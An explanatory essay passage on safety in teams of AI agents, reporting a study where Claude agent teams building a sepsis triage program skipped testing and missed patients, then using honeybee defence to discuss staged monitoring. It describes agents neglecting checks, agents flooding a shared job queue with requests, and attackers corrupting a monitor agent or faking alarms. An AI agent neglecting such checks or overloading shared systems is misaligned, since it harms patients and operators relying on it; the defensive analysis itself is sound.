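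Agents can neglect checks even when they all work for the same principal. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single Claude agents with teams of nine (a manager and eight programmers). One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to at most $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The researchers measured safety as the share of sepsis cases the program caught.

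Teams caught fewer cases than single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less with Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. Transcripts suggest that Mythos Preview teams did worse because they were less likely to test the finished program on real data, although each team had nine agents that could have done it. Teams were also less likely to notice that the program was missing patients, or to try to fix the problem if they did. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why people in a crowd often fail to help in an emergency.

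Averaged over the five models, a single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team's. Controlling for whether anyone had tested the program, found the problem and tried to fix it reduced the difference to 4 points. This doesn't prove that neglected checks caused the rest, because the researchers observed these behaviours and did not assign them. The language model that judged the transcripts also knew how each run had turned out, although it had to support every judgement with a quotation.

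Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including having agents review one another's work and telling every programmer they were personally responsible for safety. Appointing one programmer as safety lead, with the authority to change any file, worked better. The table shows the average improvement over an ordinary team.

| Change to the team | Sepsis program, percentage points | News recommender, percentage points |
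|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Written safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The second column comes from a task in which agents wrote a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. A safety lead alone made little difference there, and neglected checks explained only about a sixth of the gap between teams and single agents. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of any model on the sepsis task but the smallest on this one, at 3 points. An operator therefore can't predict from one task how well a team will behave on another.

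None of these agents was compromised or looking for a compromised agent, and all were Claude models. But the results suggest that agents could fail to examine a payload in a shared file because each leaves the job to another. Assigning one agent as a monitor would address this, although an attacker who corrupts the monitor gains its authority, including any power to change other agents' files. The monitor therefore needs more protection than the other agents, and probably less power than the safety lead had.

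#### How many defenders should respond

Honeybee colonies also rely on a few members to keep watch. *Division of labour during honeybee colony defence* explains that a small number of guards may be enough to spot a predator, but driving off a large one takes many more bees. The guards recruit others by releasing an alarm chemical from their stings.

López-Incera, Nouvian and colleagues (2021) studied how bees respond to the alarm chemical in *Honeybee communication during collective defence is shaped by predation*. They put single bees in front of a rotating leather-covered target that carried up to seven fresh stings. About 20% of the bees stung a target with no stings on it, and about 60% stung one with seven. In a second experiment with the chemical's main ingredient, stinging increased with concentration up to 25%, then declined at higher concentrations.

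To explain this pattern, the researchers simulated colonies of 100 bees that decided one after another whether to sting. Stinging killed the bee and added to the alarm. The predator killed one bee per turn until enough stings drove it away. Across 80,000 encounters, the simulation reinforced the responses that left the most bees alive. In a simple case from an earlier version of the study, *Collective defense of honeybee colonies* (2020), the predator always left after 26 stings. With the best possible defence, 48 bees survive, because 26 die stinging and the predator kills another 26. The trained colonies averaged 46.8 survivors.

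In the same study, as the share of false alarms rose from zero to 60%, the bees became less willing to sting first but joined in faster once others had stung. Colonies that spotted the predator early could be less aggressive at the start and still lose fewer bees.

Operators of AI agents could stage their response in the same way. Suppose a group has 100 agents and nine alarms in ten are false. If every agent checks itself after every alarm, ten alarms lead to 1,000 checks. If two agents check first and the other 98 follow only when those two find something, ten alarms lead to 118 checks. Staging delays the full response, so against a very infectious payload the first two checks would have to finish well within a round.

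The response also needs an upper limit. In the bee model, a very strong alarm partly signals that enough bees have already stung. These bees act in turn and can sense how many have gone before them, whereas agents that run the same AI model may all respond at once. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents sharing a limited job queue each decided to keep asking for a place, up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. An alarm that prompted every agent to check the others could overload a platform in the same way, so having software assign the checks would be safer.

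The simulated bees sometimes raised false alarms, but no attacker was faking them. In a group of agents, an attacker could keep setting off the resource-intensive second stage until the group became slow to respond, as the bees did. The first two agents should therefore also have to back their alarm with evidence.
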